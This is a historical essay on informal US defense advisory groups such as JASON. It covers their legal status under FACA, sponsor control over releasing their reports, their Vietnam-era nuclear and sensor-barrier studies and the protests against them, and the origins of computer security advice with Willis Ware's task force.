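# Informal Defense Advisory Groups as Channels for Technology Risk Ideas into US Government

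## What informal defense advisory groups are and how they work

An informal defense advisory group is a group of outsiders, mostly scientists and engineers, whom officials invite to advise a defense ministry without making it an official committee. The United States has relied on such groups since the 1950s. A few have met every summer for decades, while others met only once, for a day or a few weeks. Members usually keep their ordinary jobs. They advise the agency that pays for the work, known as the sponsor, which usually decides who else may see the advice.

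Most of this work concerns weapons, sensors and the like, but sometimes a member, an official or an outsider claims that a technology could cause serious harm, and a group has to judge whether the claim is correct. Advisory groups have brought such claims, called technology risk ideas here, to the Department of Defense on subjects as different as nuclear testing, computer break-ins, carbon dioxide and artificial intelligence. It is harder to say how much the groups mattered, because that depends on who raised the question, who funded the work, who could read the answer, and whether any official then acted differently.

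### Why a ministry asks outsiders

The Pentagon employs many scientists, but they often lack distance from their work. Secret research gets little outside criticism because researchers can't submit it to journals for peer review and work in small, closed circles. JASON, a self-selecting group of academic scientists, has studied technical questions for US agencies since 1960. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) reported that its members regard classified science as their niche because it gets little outside criticism.

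Insiders also have reasons to be polite. One of JASON's sponsors described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical agency director who suspects that a favored technology does not work. The agency's own advisory board recommends "further research" to avoid giving offense, so the director asks JASON for a frank assessment. Handing the group an unworkable technology, the sponsor said, was "like throwing raw meat to a lion." Finkbeiner also reports a real case in which the Army wanted a tank-mounted rail gun, which uses electric current to fire projectiles along a pair of metal rails. JASON found that such a gun could outshoot ordinary artillery but that nobody could shrink it to fit a tank, and the Pentagon's research office canceled the program.

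This bluntness is also useful when JASON is asked to check other people's warnings. In 2008, intelligence staff asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves had any significance for national security. JASON concluded that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and could pose no threat, according to *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a watchdog group. In a 2011 study of solar storms and the electric grid, one of JASON's tasks was to check whether a worst-case scenario from an analyst, Mr. Kappenman, was plausible.

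Nearly all the testimony that such advice is valuable comes from the people who give it or pay for it. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that JASON's members were often arrogant and naive as well as smart and objective, but the sponsors would discuss the group's influence only in general terms. The claim that JASON has saved the government billions of dollars is a guess by its own members.

### Standing groups, study groups, forums and boards

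JASON is a standing group that has lasted for decades, works for many agencies and chooses its own members. Finkbeiner considered it unique among the government's sources of scientific advice. The National Academy of Sciences also chooses its own members, but it prefers unclassified work and can take years to finish a report.

An agency study group has closer ties to its sponsor than JASON does. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has one called the Information Science and Technology group. Finkbeiner wrote that it resembles JASON in size and speed, but that DARPA created it and helps choose its members, who typically rotate out after a few years. A group like this knows the agency's programs well but has little independent standing if it disagrees with the agency.

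Invitation-only forums produce conversation more than reports. An organizer, often a contractor, brings officials, executives and academics to a closed meeting where guests speak for themselves and don't vote on recommendations. The best-known example is the Highlands Forum, a series of meetings on information technology that the Pentagon sponsored from the 1990s. A forum's influence is especially hard to trace because it may leave no document.

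A chartered board, by contrast, is an official federal advisory committee whose members are appointed by the department and whose meetings each require a public notice. It is not an informal group, but it serves as the standard of comparison. For seventy years the main one was the Defense Science Board. According to the *Defense Science Board* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, it dates from 1956 and was the idea of the second Hoover Commission, a body on government reorganization. The Defense Innovation Board, which dated from 2016, drew on the technology industry.

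On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. In its announcement, the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, promised an end to an "alphabet-soup era" of overlapping groups (War Department, 2026). The Defense Science Board had dealt with hard technical problems and the Defense Innovation Board with the department's own processes, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026), which reported that an alumnus had joined the new board in March. The board was meeting by May. The department has also continued to create chartered committees. Kime (2026), in *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health*, reported in October that it would form one on the performance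 and health of troops.

### JASON's founding and membership

JASON began in January 1960, when about 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, formed it to advise a government still alarmed by Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The Pentagon had given them money to spend a summer learning about its problems, Finkbeiner told National Public Radio in WAMC's 2019 story *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of a founding member, took the name from the Greek myth of Jason and the Golden Fleece, and it is not an acronym.

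Only JASON's management can invite new members, and the management appoints itself. Members may stay as long as they like unless the management asks them to leave. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, a biochemist about to become head of the group, had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median. Long service gives sponsors a kind of institutional memory. JASON's right to choose its members keeps sponsors from packing the group, and JASON gave up its DARPA money in 2002 to keep that right. But a group that chooses its own members can reproduce its own outlook. In 2011 women made up a tenth of the members, and physicists still made up half, though JASON had by then spent two decades adding biologists.

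Estimates of JASON's size vary. Finkbeiner gave 30 to 40 scientists in 2011, and NPR gave about 60 in 2019. *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a Pentagon notice from May 2026 copied on the contract-listing site HigherGov, gives about 70. The group may not have grown steadily, though, because the FAS notice of Finkbeiner's 2006 book on JASON described the 36 members she had interviewed as roughly half the total. Some counts may leave out the senior advisers, who remain members after they stop doing regular studies.

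### One study, from proposal to release

Most JASON studies leave little public record, but one that the National Science Foundation (NSF) commissioned in 2019 is an exception. Although NSF is a civilian agency, the study followed the same procedure that defense sponsors use.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, manages JASON under an umbrella agreement with the Pentagon. An official told Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, that the agreement itself buys no research, but any government agency can use it to place a task order, in effect a small contract for a single study. According to HigherGov, the manager's duties include writing the proposals, hosting at least four meetings a year, providing classified facilities and computers, and coordinating each final report. JASON's scientists negotiate the question with the sponsor.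 "We work with the sponsor to find the right study," Joyce told Finkbeiner. The question has to be specific and answerable, and JASON turns away policy questions and, as a rule, social science.

That negotiation produces the charge, a written question or statement of work. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), for example, reprints its charge from NSF, whose officials feared that other governments were exploiting the openness of American university research. The charge had six questions, including what openness was worth, what it risked, and whether some fields of basic research needed tighter control. NSF also made the most important decision about publication before the study began, by asking for an unclassified report that universities could circulate and discuss, with sensitive details in a classified appendix.

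According to Finkbeiner, all JASON members hold top-secret clearances, so the panel could look at intelligence as well as open sources on the Chinese government's conduct. Eleven named people, most of them science officials and university leaders, briefed the group, as did unnamed representatives of the intelligence agencies and law enforcement. One of the eleven, Sethuraman Panchanathan of Arizona State University, became NSF's director the following year.

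JASON members do their main work of the year in La Jolla, California, where they spend about six weeks of the summer in what they describe as grubby little offices. In a summer study like this, invited experts hear briefings, argue, calculate and write. Members were paid $850 a day in 2004, a fraction of what they could earn advising industry. Each study has leaders, who for NSF's follow-up study in the summer of 2023 were Tom Prince, Kate Scholberg and Scott Kemp (slides by Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024, in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*).

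Reports come out months later. The 2019 report is dated December and contains nine findings and nine recommendations. JASON advised NSF to treat failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity, on a par with scientific misconduct. It advised against closing off whole fields, and in particular against new categories of "controlled unclassified information," a label for material that is not secret but that agencies still restrict.

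NSF, the sponsor, then chose to publish the report. Its director, France Córdova, said at the release that the agency had wanted "a clear picture" of the problem and help in deciding what to do about it. Congress returned to the subject in 2022 with a law requiring NSF to identify research that might involve controlled information, and NSF commissioned the 2023 study partly to meet that requirement. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised judging sensitivity project by project instead of drawing up a master list of sensitive fields.

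JASON very occasionally takes up a question that no sponsor has asked. In 2020, its members decided on their own to study how university laboratories could reopen safely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Those briefings took place without public notice, and citizens had no right to attend. The law would have required an official committee to provide both notice and access. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 out of concern that advisory committees had multiplied without control and let private interests influence government out of public view. An agency that sets up a committee under the Act must file a charter that states the committee's purpose and lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. The agency must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public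 and make the committee's records available. A federal employee, called the designated federal officer, approves the agenda and attends the meetings.

The Act allows exceptions, and defense committees use them heavily. For instance, the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) lists the place, dates and responsible officer for three days of closed meetings in Huntsville, Alabama. In that case, FACA guaranteed the public only notice of the meetings.

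JASON does not have to provide even that. FACA covers groups that an agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice, and courts have generally read "utilizes" narrowly. The General Services Administration, which writes the government-wide rules, excludes groups created by a contractor or other private body, provided that the executive branch does not actually manage or control them. JASON created itself and selects its members, and MITRE, a contractor, runs its affairs. On the usual reading, it therefore has the same legal position as a consulting firm that supplies research to the government. The rules also exclude meetings where people give individual advice and the group makes no collective recommendation, which is how many invitation-only forums fall outside the Act.

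The exclusion depends on facts that can change. The more an agency chooses the members, sets the agenda and runs the meetings of a contractor's group, the weaker the group's claim to be independent of the agency. An agency study group whose members DARPA helps to select has a weaker claim on this point than JASON.

### Who decides whether anyone can read the report

The sponsor almost always decides whether an informal group's report becomes public. Many reports can't be released because they are classified. Half to three-quarters of JASON's studies were secret when Finkbeiner wrote, and FAS puts the unclassified share at about half. Unclassified reports are not necessarily public either.

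In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture sponsored a JASON study called *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who spent years getting JASON reports released, requested a copy in August 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. Seven months later the department refused to release any of the study's 133 pages, although it was unclassified.

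USDA (2019) explained in its refusal letter that the law exempts an agency's internal memorandums from disclosure when they record deliberation before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly and the public does not mistake a proposal for a policy. Outside consultants wrote this report, but USDA reasoned that it could treat the report as internal because the agency had solicited it for its own deliberations. Since the report contained advice that preceded a policy, USDA concluded that it could withhold it. JD Wyllie, who signed the letter, did not discuss releasing the factual parts separately, although the law tells agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate out, and a study of measurement techniques must have contained many facts.

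This is odd given how JASON is treated under FACA. JASON counts as an outside body belonging to a contractor when deciding whether the public may attend its meetings, but its reports count as internal government memos when deciding whether the public may read them. Both positions have a legal basis, and together they leave the sponsor with nearly complete control over public access.

Aftergood appealed, and the crop study now appears on FAS's list of unclassified JASON reports, which suggests that it was eventually released. Other requests have been less successful. In February 2021 the Department of Defense (2021) answered a request that Aftergood had made in January 2015. It had found 528 pages, and the Pentagon's JASON program manager had decided to withhold all of them as technical data with military uses. The FAS list also mentions a 2018 study of satellite performance for the National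 Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The government classified the study, which had been unclassified, when someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Chartered boards are somewhat more open, though less open than their charters might suggest. Under the access rules in the Defense Science Board's *DSB Reports*, anyone may read unclassified reports and summaries, only holders of a government identity card may read reports with limited distribution, and secret reports stay on a classified network. The board's February 2025 briefing on the security and reliability of generative AI has limited distribution, so outsiders can learn that the board studied the subject but cannot read its conclusions. By contrast, outsiders may never learn that a JASON study took place.

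### Experts, influence and how to tell

Political scientists call networks of experts who shape policy "epistemic communities." Their members have recognized expertise and share an understanding of how some part of the world works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Emanuel Adler applied the term to nuclear arms control in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He argued that a circle of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, carried it into the Kennedy administration, and spread it to Soviet counterparts through meetings and negotiations, which helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. One objection is that officials choose which experts to listen to. If leaders in Washington and Moscow already wanted to cap an expensive arms race, they would have promoted the experts whose theory recommended it,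 and those experts' success would be more a consequence of the policy than its cause. JASON fits the idea only in part. Its members say they stay out of policy, yet Finkbeiner describes the founders as having "inherited a need to control nuclear weapons."

The objection applies to every advisory group, and answering it requires distinguishing three levels of influence. Delivery means officials received the advice. Uptake means an official act used it. Difference means the decision would probably have been different without it.

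Delivery is the easiest to establish, either from a dated report addressed to a sponsor or from a list of officials who attended a briefing. A reply is stronger evidence, but it proves only that someone read the report, or at least answered it. For reports from 2009 to 2013, the Defense Science Board's list has a "DOD Feedback" column, which names a military service or office for 14 of 29 entries and shows a dash for the rest.

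Advice has been taken up only if it is recognizable in a document or decision, such as a directive, budget line, law or canceled contract. For example, the Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Uptake can also lapse. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the principles.

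Whether advice made a difference is the hardest thing to show, because it requires evidence of what would have happened without it. That includes what officials intended before the advice arrived, what other advisers were telling them, and whether the timing fits. Participants' memories help, but advisers and sponsors both like a story in which the advice mattered. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies. Finkbeiner reports that the Pentagon ended the rail gun program on JASON's advice, which is good evidence of uptake. It is only suggestive evidence that the advice made a difference, because a sponsor who asks JASON about a doubtful technology may be looking for permission to cancel it.

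In a 2019 study for NSF, JASON recommended that the foundation support reaffirming a 1985 presidential directive that keeps basic research unrestricted as far as possible. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which covers science policy, NSF responded that its governing board had "strongly reaffirmed" the directive's principles in a statement. The board issued that statement in 2018, a year before JASON reported, so the report could not have prompted it.

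## JASON's Vietnam studies, 1966–1972

In the summer of 1966, JASON's members spent about six weeks at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studying the Vietnam War. The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since March 1965 in Operation Rolling Thunder, and many of the scientists doubted that the bombing was achieving anything. One group examined the bombing, another designed a barrier to stop men and supplies from moving south, and four members studied what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons. Within weeks, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered work to begin on the barrier. Whether he read the nuclear study is unknown.

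### A nuclear study that nobody ordered

In *What is JASON?* (2003), Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, traced the nuclear study to an informal party, probably in the spring of 1966. There, a senior officer with access to President Johnson suggested that American forces could "toss in a nuke" now and then, so that the enemy would never know what to expect. Dyson could not tell whether the man was joking. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he had identified the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who advised Johnson privately.

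Two of his co-authors remembered the origin differently. In a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, a research group that later obtained the report, the physicist Steven Weinberg recalled a rumor at a summer study that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons. The chemist Robert Gomer thought he had been the main instigator, and he does not describe a party in *What is JASON?*. The fourth author was Courtenay Wright of the University of Chicago.

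In *An Insider's Account* (2003), Seymour Deitchman thought that McNamara or his assistant secretary John McNaughton might have raised the subject of nuclear weapons. At the time, Deitchman worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that managed JASON, and had just spent two years at the Pentagon organizing research for the war. Officers had often told him that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia Pass, a mountain road that carried much of the traffic from North Vietnam into Laos. But he said that his account of how such talk reached McNamara was speculation.

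DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for JASON's studies as a block, and the members chose their topics each summer after talking to officials. The Pentagon had to authorize briefings, but Deitchman knew of no topic it had turned down. This allowed four scientists to use government funding to investigate a remark made at a party, without an official request.

Gomer considered any use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam "immoral folly" and feared the precedent, but he expected such arguments to "cut little ice" with the people in power. Weinberg gave two other reasons for leaving ethics out of the report. Moral argument would make readers doubt the group's impartiality, and any official who read the report would consider himself as good a judge of right and wrong as they were. Weinberg also admitted that the conclusions were pretty much what the group had expected, and that he would not have helped if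 he had expected different ones. He insisted that they did the analysis honestly, and it could still be sound, but a sponsor who took them for neutral technicians would have been mistaken.

### Targets, trees and retaliation

Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) spent three man-months on *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* and called it only a beginning. They considered strikes on military targets inside the war zone and excluded attacks meant to destroy the economy of North Vietnam or China.

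The JASON scientists found few troop targets that would justify a nuclear weapon. In two Army war games, each nuclear strike caused an average of about 100 enemy casualties, but the enemy in those games was fighting a large conventional battle. In Vietnam, enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover and were harder to find than to destroy. In one exercise, the crew of a two-seat reconnaissance plane made eight flights over targets that included an infantry company and a line of trucks, and detected none of them. A slower plane detected 31 percent of its targets.

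Bridges, airfields and missile sites were better targets. Nuclear weapons could also block mountain roads by knocking down the forest on either side. But as the authors pointed out, "a tree can only be blown down once." After that, the fallen trunks would shelter the men clearing the road from the next blast. The authors guessed, and said they were guessing, that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails within a month or two of a strike by several hundred weapons of 100 kilotons each. (One kiloton equals the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

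For attacks on supply lines in general, the JASON authors used a RAND Corporation estimate that one nuclear weapon was as effective as about 12 conventional bombing flights. An all-nuclear Rolling Thunder would therefore need about 3,000 weapons a year. They argued that war games had made nuclear weapons look more useful because the games lasted only days and committed large forces at once, so they could not reproduce a long, indecisive war in which the enemy withdrew into the forest.

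American forces, by contrast, were packed into 14 bases containing about 70 target areas, each some two miles across. If the Soviet Union gave the guerrillas about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons, a coordinated attack on every area would essentially destroy American fighting power in Vietnam. Allowing for half the weapons to fail or fall into American hands raised the number to 150, still a small share of the Soviet stockpile. China could supply only enough for sporadic attacks, but even those would do serious damage. "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" estimated that explosions at three bases would kill perhaps 5,000 American troops, as many casualties as the war was then causing in a year.

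They sketched two such attacks. In one, guerrillas drove a bomb onto a helicopter base in a captured American truck, and in the other, a diver towed one into the harbor at Da Nang. Blast shelters could protect much of the force for about a tenth of what the United States had already invested in the bases. But building them would take time and would signal to the enemy that Washington expected a nuclear war.

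Weinberg remembered the report as confined to military questions, but its last sections went beyond them. Dyson and colleagues warned that guerrillas elsewhere would try to get nuclear weapons too, naming the Panama Canal, Venezuela's oil pipelines and Tel Aviv as possible targets. They also restated Gomer's argument about precedent in terms of American interests, saying that using even one weapon would cross a threshold that everyone recognized and weaken the barriers to further use, with "uniformly bad" political effects.

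The report, dated March 1967, stayed secret for 35 years. According to *FOIA Discovery & How Nautilus Got the Story*, by the Nautilus Institute, the institute's director, Peter Hayes, asked for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act in 1984 and received only a form reply. The institute asked again in 1988 and revived the request in 1999. A new round of reviews after the September 2001 attacks delayed the release, and the report arrived on December 4, 2002. The Pentagon had removed some passages, mostly on the weight and yield of weapons, and Dyson agreed that those details should stay secret. Kucia reported in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* that the public could read the rest from March 9, 2003.

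### A barrier made of mines, microphones and aircraft

The idea of a barrier came from outside JASON. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, proposed it to McNaughton in January 1966 as a 160-mile line of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos. If the line stopped infiltration, the bombing of the North could stop too. The Joint Chiefs objected that it would take six or seven divisions and up to four years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

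Meanwhile, JASON's members were looking for a way to end the bombing. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, asked McNamara whether he would welcome their help, and McNamara said yes. Deitchman and five members then worked out the basic scheme in one afternoon at a spring planning meeting in a Massachusetts girls' school.

JASON's version of the barrier relied on aircraft instead of a garrisoned wall. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed one zone against people on foot and another against trucks. The first was about 100 by 20 kilometers and lay just south of the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam and across the border in Laos. Planes would keep dropping small mines called Gravel on part of it to stop troops from opening new trails. On trails already in use, they might also scatter aspirin-sized bomblets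 that would explode loudly underfoot without causing injury. Air-dropped microphones would pick up the noise and radio it to patrol planes, whose crews would call in strikes with Sadeye cluster bombs, which spread small explosives over a wide area. Other planes would then mine the ground again.

In the truck zone, about 100 by 40 kilometers, planes would drop a sensor every mile or so along each usable road, and patrol crews would listen day and night for engines. At dusk, aircraft would scatter mines that would later disarm themselves so that friendly ground teams could work in the area.

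The plan called for 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 Sadeye clusters and 1,600 sensors every month, and possibly 25 million of the tiny noisemakers. Its estimated running cost was about $800 million a year, excluding lost aircraft and the price of existing planes and factories. Most of that money would go on Gravel and Sadeyes.

The JASON scientists expected the North Vietnamese to respond to the barrier within a few months by sweeping the mines, fooling the sensors, moving up anti-aircraft guns, or shifting their supplies to the sea or to Cambodia. They therefore thought it worth building only as the first stage of a system that would keep improving. Estimates of the traffic were also so poor that even a wholly successful barrier might take some time to show results. They advised the Pentagon to spend a few months on design and testing, and to deploy the barrier only if the prospects still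 looked promising.

### From McNamara's desk to the Ho Chi Minh Trail

JASON's group presented its results to McNamara on August 30. The study of the bombing had found no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. McNaughton had heard the same findings a few days earlier and complained, as if the scientists had failed, that the data could not show whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman recalled that McNamara cut the briefing short because he had already read the report, opened it to pages he had marked, and asked mainly about the barrier. In early September McNamara discussed the barrier again with some of the members at a house on Cape Cod. They told him it had about a one-in-twenty chance of success, and he decided to go ahead.

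On September 15, McNamara put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of the project and gave him a year to get the first part working. He had sent JASON's study to the Joint Chiefs but did not wait for their answer. In April, General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, had advised against a barrier. Wheeler's reply, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, called the date optimistic but conceded that the idea might shorten the war and that trying it would settle the question quickly. In October, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed spending about $1 billion on the barrier and assigning it 10,000 to 20,000 troops. In January 1967 the White House gave the project its highest priority for spending.

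Marines began building the eastern part, a ground line in South Vietnam, in the summer of 1967, though they disagreed with the whole idea. When North Vietnamese forces besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh in January 1968, commanders diverted the sensors to defend it. The sensors worked very well there, as even the Marines acknowledged. Work on the line never resumed, and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird canceled it in March 1969.

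The western part, Igloo White, began operating in Laos at the end of 1967. Aircraft dropped most of its roughly 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads that carried North Vietnam's supplies south. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched each signal to a map of the trail. Bombers could sometimes arrive within five minutes. The sensors also reacted to wind, thunder and frogs, and the North Vietnamese tried to confuse them by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees.

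Nobody ever settled how well the sensor system worked. The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, then 10,000 and 20,000 in the next two. Senate staff noted that the last figure exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had, and intelligence agencies discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, suggested that the critics might have exaggerated. It cited the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But the published claims do not separate trucks found by sensors from the rest, and the AC-130 gunship, the deadliest aircraft on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, found most of its targets itself. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail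 undetected.

The barrier did not replace the bombing, as Fisher and the scientists had hoped it would. When Johnson halted the attacks on the North in 1968, the military shifted the bombing to the trail in Laos, where JASON's sensors helped direct it.

### Which advice made a difference

McNamara's marked copy is good evidence that JASON's barrier proposal reached him, and Starbird's appointment proves that the government acted on it. The evidence that JASON changed the outcome is weaker. McNamara had Fisher's proposal before JASON started and wanted an alternative to the bombing, and Deitchman recalled that the barrier appealed to him as something new to try. JASON probably mattered most by giving him a version that avoided the Joint Chiefs' main objection, which was the need for six or seven divisions, and that carried the authority of famous physicists. He might have tried some kind of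 barrier without JASON, but its design would have been different.

No comparable evidence exists for the nuclear study. Dyson was sure the report went to JASON's Pentagon sponsors, but he remembered no official reaction and said it "disappeared from sight." Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research chief until about the time of the study, told Hayes in 2003 he did not recall any briefing on it. Hal Lewis, who chaired JASON at the time, remembered the meeting with McNamara as a lunch about the barrier.

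Deitchman disagreed. He believed McNamara knew the nuclear findings, because they were part of the summer's overall report, though he could not remember anyone mentioning them at either meeting. But the barrier report is dated August 1966, and the nuclear report did not come out until the following March, six months after McNamara opened his marked copy. McNamara could have seen a draft, but no known document shows that he or anyone else with a say in the decision read the study.

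Deitchman's other evidence is that he returned to the Pentagon that fall, heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and inferred that McNamara had put a stop to it. Later writers have relied on this account. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, a 2019 article by the government watchdog POGO, quotes his recollection as its only evidence that the study had an effect. Levi, in *Are the JASONs' Arguments Still Valid?*, wrote that officials shelved the option after the study, but conceded that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it. The talk had not ended, however, because in February 1968, as Hayes reminded Deitchman, Wheeler asked the Pacific commander to have planners look at nuclear options for Khe Sanh.

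The study might not have changed even a careful Pentagon reader's mind, because Dyson and colleagues acknowledged that most military experts already thought any advantage of using nuclear weapons was not worth the political damage. Advice against doing something is also hard to trace because following it may require no action, whereas a defense secretary who accepts a barrier has to appoint a general and find a billion dollars.

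### The Pentagon Papers and the protests

The nuclear study first hurt its authors because its title was public while its contents were secret. In 1968 a Columbia University student who had planned to work with Gomer in Chicago announced that he could not work with someone who had taken part in the study. Dyson's friends in France and Italy saw his name on a report about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia and assumed that it supported using them. Weinberg could not tell anyone that the report argued against their use.

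Columbia was already a center of protest. Students who occupied one of its buildings in April 1968 demanded that the university cut its ties with the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to ZNetwork's *NYU and Columbia University's IDA Pentagon Connection*.

In June 1971, newspapers began to publish the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The public already knew about the electronic barrier, which McNamara had announced at a press conference in 1967, but the papers revealed JASON's part in it. Deitchman noted that the published excerpt summarized the scientists' conclusions but left out their detailed work on how the trail system functioned.

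Protesters then began to target individual scientists. On April 24, 1972, professors from 20 New York-area colleges, along with students and other activists, occupied Columbia's physics building, according to Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation*. That June, protesters in Paris forced the cancellation of a lecture by Murray Gell-Mann, one of the barrier's designers, and in July others forced the cancellation of Sidney Drell's lectures in Rome and Corsica. Physics Today reported that activists had also handed out leaflets at the homes of two Columbia physicists, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman.

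### Complicity and the members' replies

The critics made their fullest case in *Science Against the People* (Schwartz, 1972), a December 1972 booklet that accused JASON's scientists of helping to invent "automated warfare." Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, had worked on arms control at JASON's 1962 summer study and had not been invited back, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Schwartz*.

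Critics objected partly because the scientists had helped design a system that killed people, and they did not accept that a technical adviser could be neutral about its use. In *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*, the activist Weinrub wondered whether physicists hid behind a pretense of "political innocence." A statement he published about the Paris protest began by mentioning pellet bombs that had killed more than a thousand people in the North Vietnamese town of Nam Dinh.

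The critics also objected to secrecy. Members kept their reputations as professors and lent the Pentagon the prestige of academic science while doing work that they were "not free to answer" for, in the words of the booklet's text as archived by Science for the People, a radical scientists' movement. Students and colleagues could not judge the advice, so they could not hold the advisers to account. The critics were wrong to see the nuclear study as a plan for nuclear war, but their mistake supports their objection, because secrecy had hidden the evidence that would have corrected them.

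Members complained in 1972 that the leaflets contained lies and distortions. Dyson went further in 1998, saying that the barrier was not really JASON's work but that of a separate, higher-level group in Massachusetts that called itself JASON East. His account is inconsistent with the report, whose cover carries the name of the JASON Division and whose contributors include Gell-Mann, Lewis and Marvin Goldberger, one of JASON's founders. Deitchman, who helped to write it, recalled doing most of his work on it at Santa Barbara.

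The barrier's stated purpose was a better defense for its designers. They argued in 1966 that cutting the flow of troops and supplies could reduce casualties and the risk of a wider war, and they chose a nearly uninhabited area for the minefields. But they had also planned for thousands of cluster bombs a month, and they had no control over how commanders later used the sensors.

Dyson stayed in JASON because his work for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War had taught him that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. The astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter resigned because he did not want to be associated with the government during the Vietnam War. Dyson respected that decision, and agreed with his interviewer that Weinberg and the physicist Francis Low had left too. Dyson's argument for staying depends on someone in government listening. His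 best example was the nuclear study, and he admitted that he did not know whether it had done any good, though he still felt good about having written it.

None of these recollections contains an outright apology. Weinberg regretted that classification had made JASON's role look more sinister than it was. Dyson's strongest complaint was about a different document, the Army study that supplied the war games. It included a history of colonial wars, in which historians found that imperial powers usually lost when they spent most of their money on fighting and usually won when they spent more on improving civilian life. The Army classified the whole study as secret. Dyson thought that making the history public might have changed the strategy of the war.

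## Computer security and information warfare: the Ware task force and the Highlands Forum

Secrecy also held back advice that had little to do with Vietnam. In April 1967, Willis Ware told a conference in Atlantic City that the newest computers were vulnerable to spies and thieves. Ware was a computer scientist at RAND, a research institute that works largely for the military. By the autumn he was leading a Pentagon task force on the problem. The Pentagon classified the task force's report, so civilian agencies and most of the computer industry could not read it for nine years. When defense officials again worried about attacks on networks in the 1990s, one of the channels they used was the Highlands Forum, which produced no reports.

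### A warning in Atlantic City

Until the 1960s, most computers ran one batch of jobs at a time in a closed room, and locking the room provided most of the security they needed. Time-sharing computers switched between users so quickly that each hardly noticed the others, and some users sat at distant terminals. One user's information could leak to another, accidentally or deliberately.

In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) went through the weak points of a shared computer. A spy could tap the telephone lines or pick up radio signals from the circuits. An operator could replace the controlling program with a doctored one, and a maintenance engineer could learn how the protections worked and rewire the machine to bypass them. A user could pose as somebody else. Ware thought that a clever programmer and an engineer working together could bug a computer so well that nobody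 would notice for a long time. He gave no example of espionage against a shared computer, and said his session would assume that the problem existed, "at least in principle if not in fact." In the paper's abstract, he asked whether a foreign government might set its professional spies to work on a computer network.

Ware believed that protecting information was easier for the military than for companies, because the law already defined classified information and bound the people who handled it. Companies had no agreed categories for private information and perhaps no common code of ethics. He suggested treating protection as an engineering trade-off, in which the owner weighs what the information is worth to him against what an outsider would spend to get it.

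### The request to ARPA

The preface to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) traces the Pentagon's own interest to a different source, a position paper from the Research Security Administrators that asked the department to act. Contractors and military commands were buying shared computers in growing numbers and did not know how to protect secrets on them. The Pentagon's security policy office decided that the question was technical and passed it to the research office. In June 1967 an official there asked ARPA (later DARPA) to form a task force.

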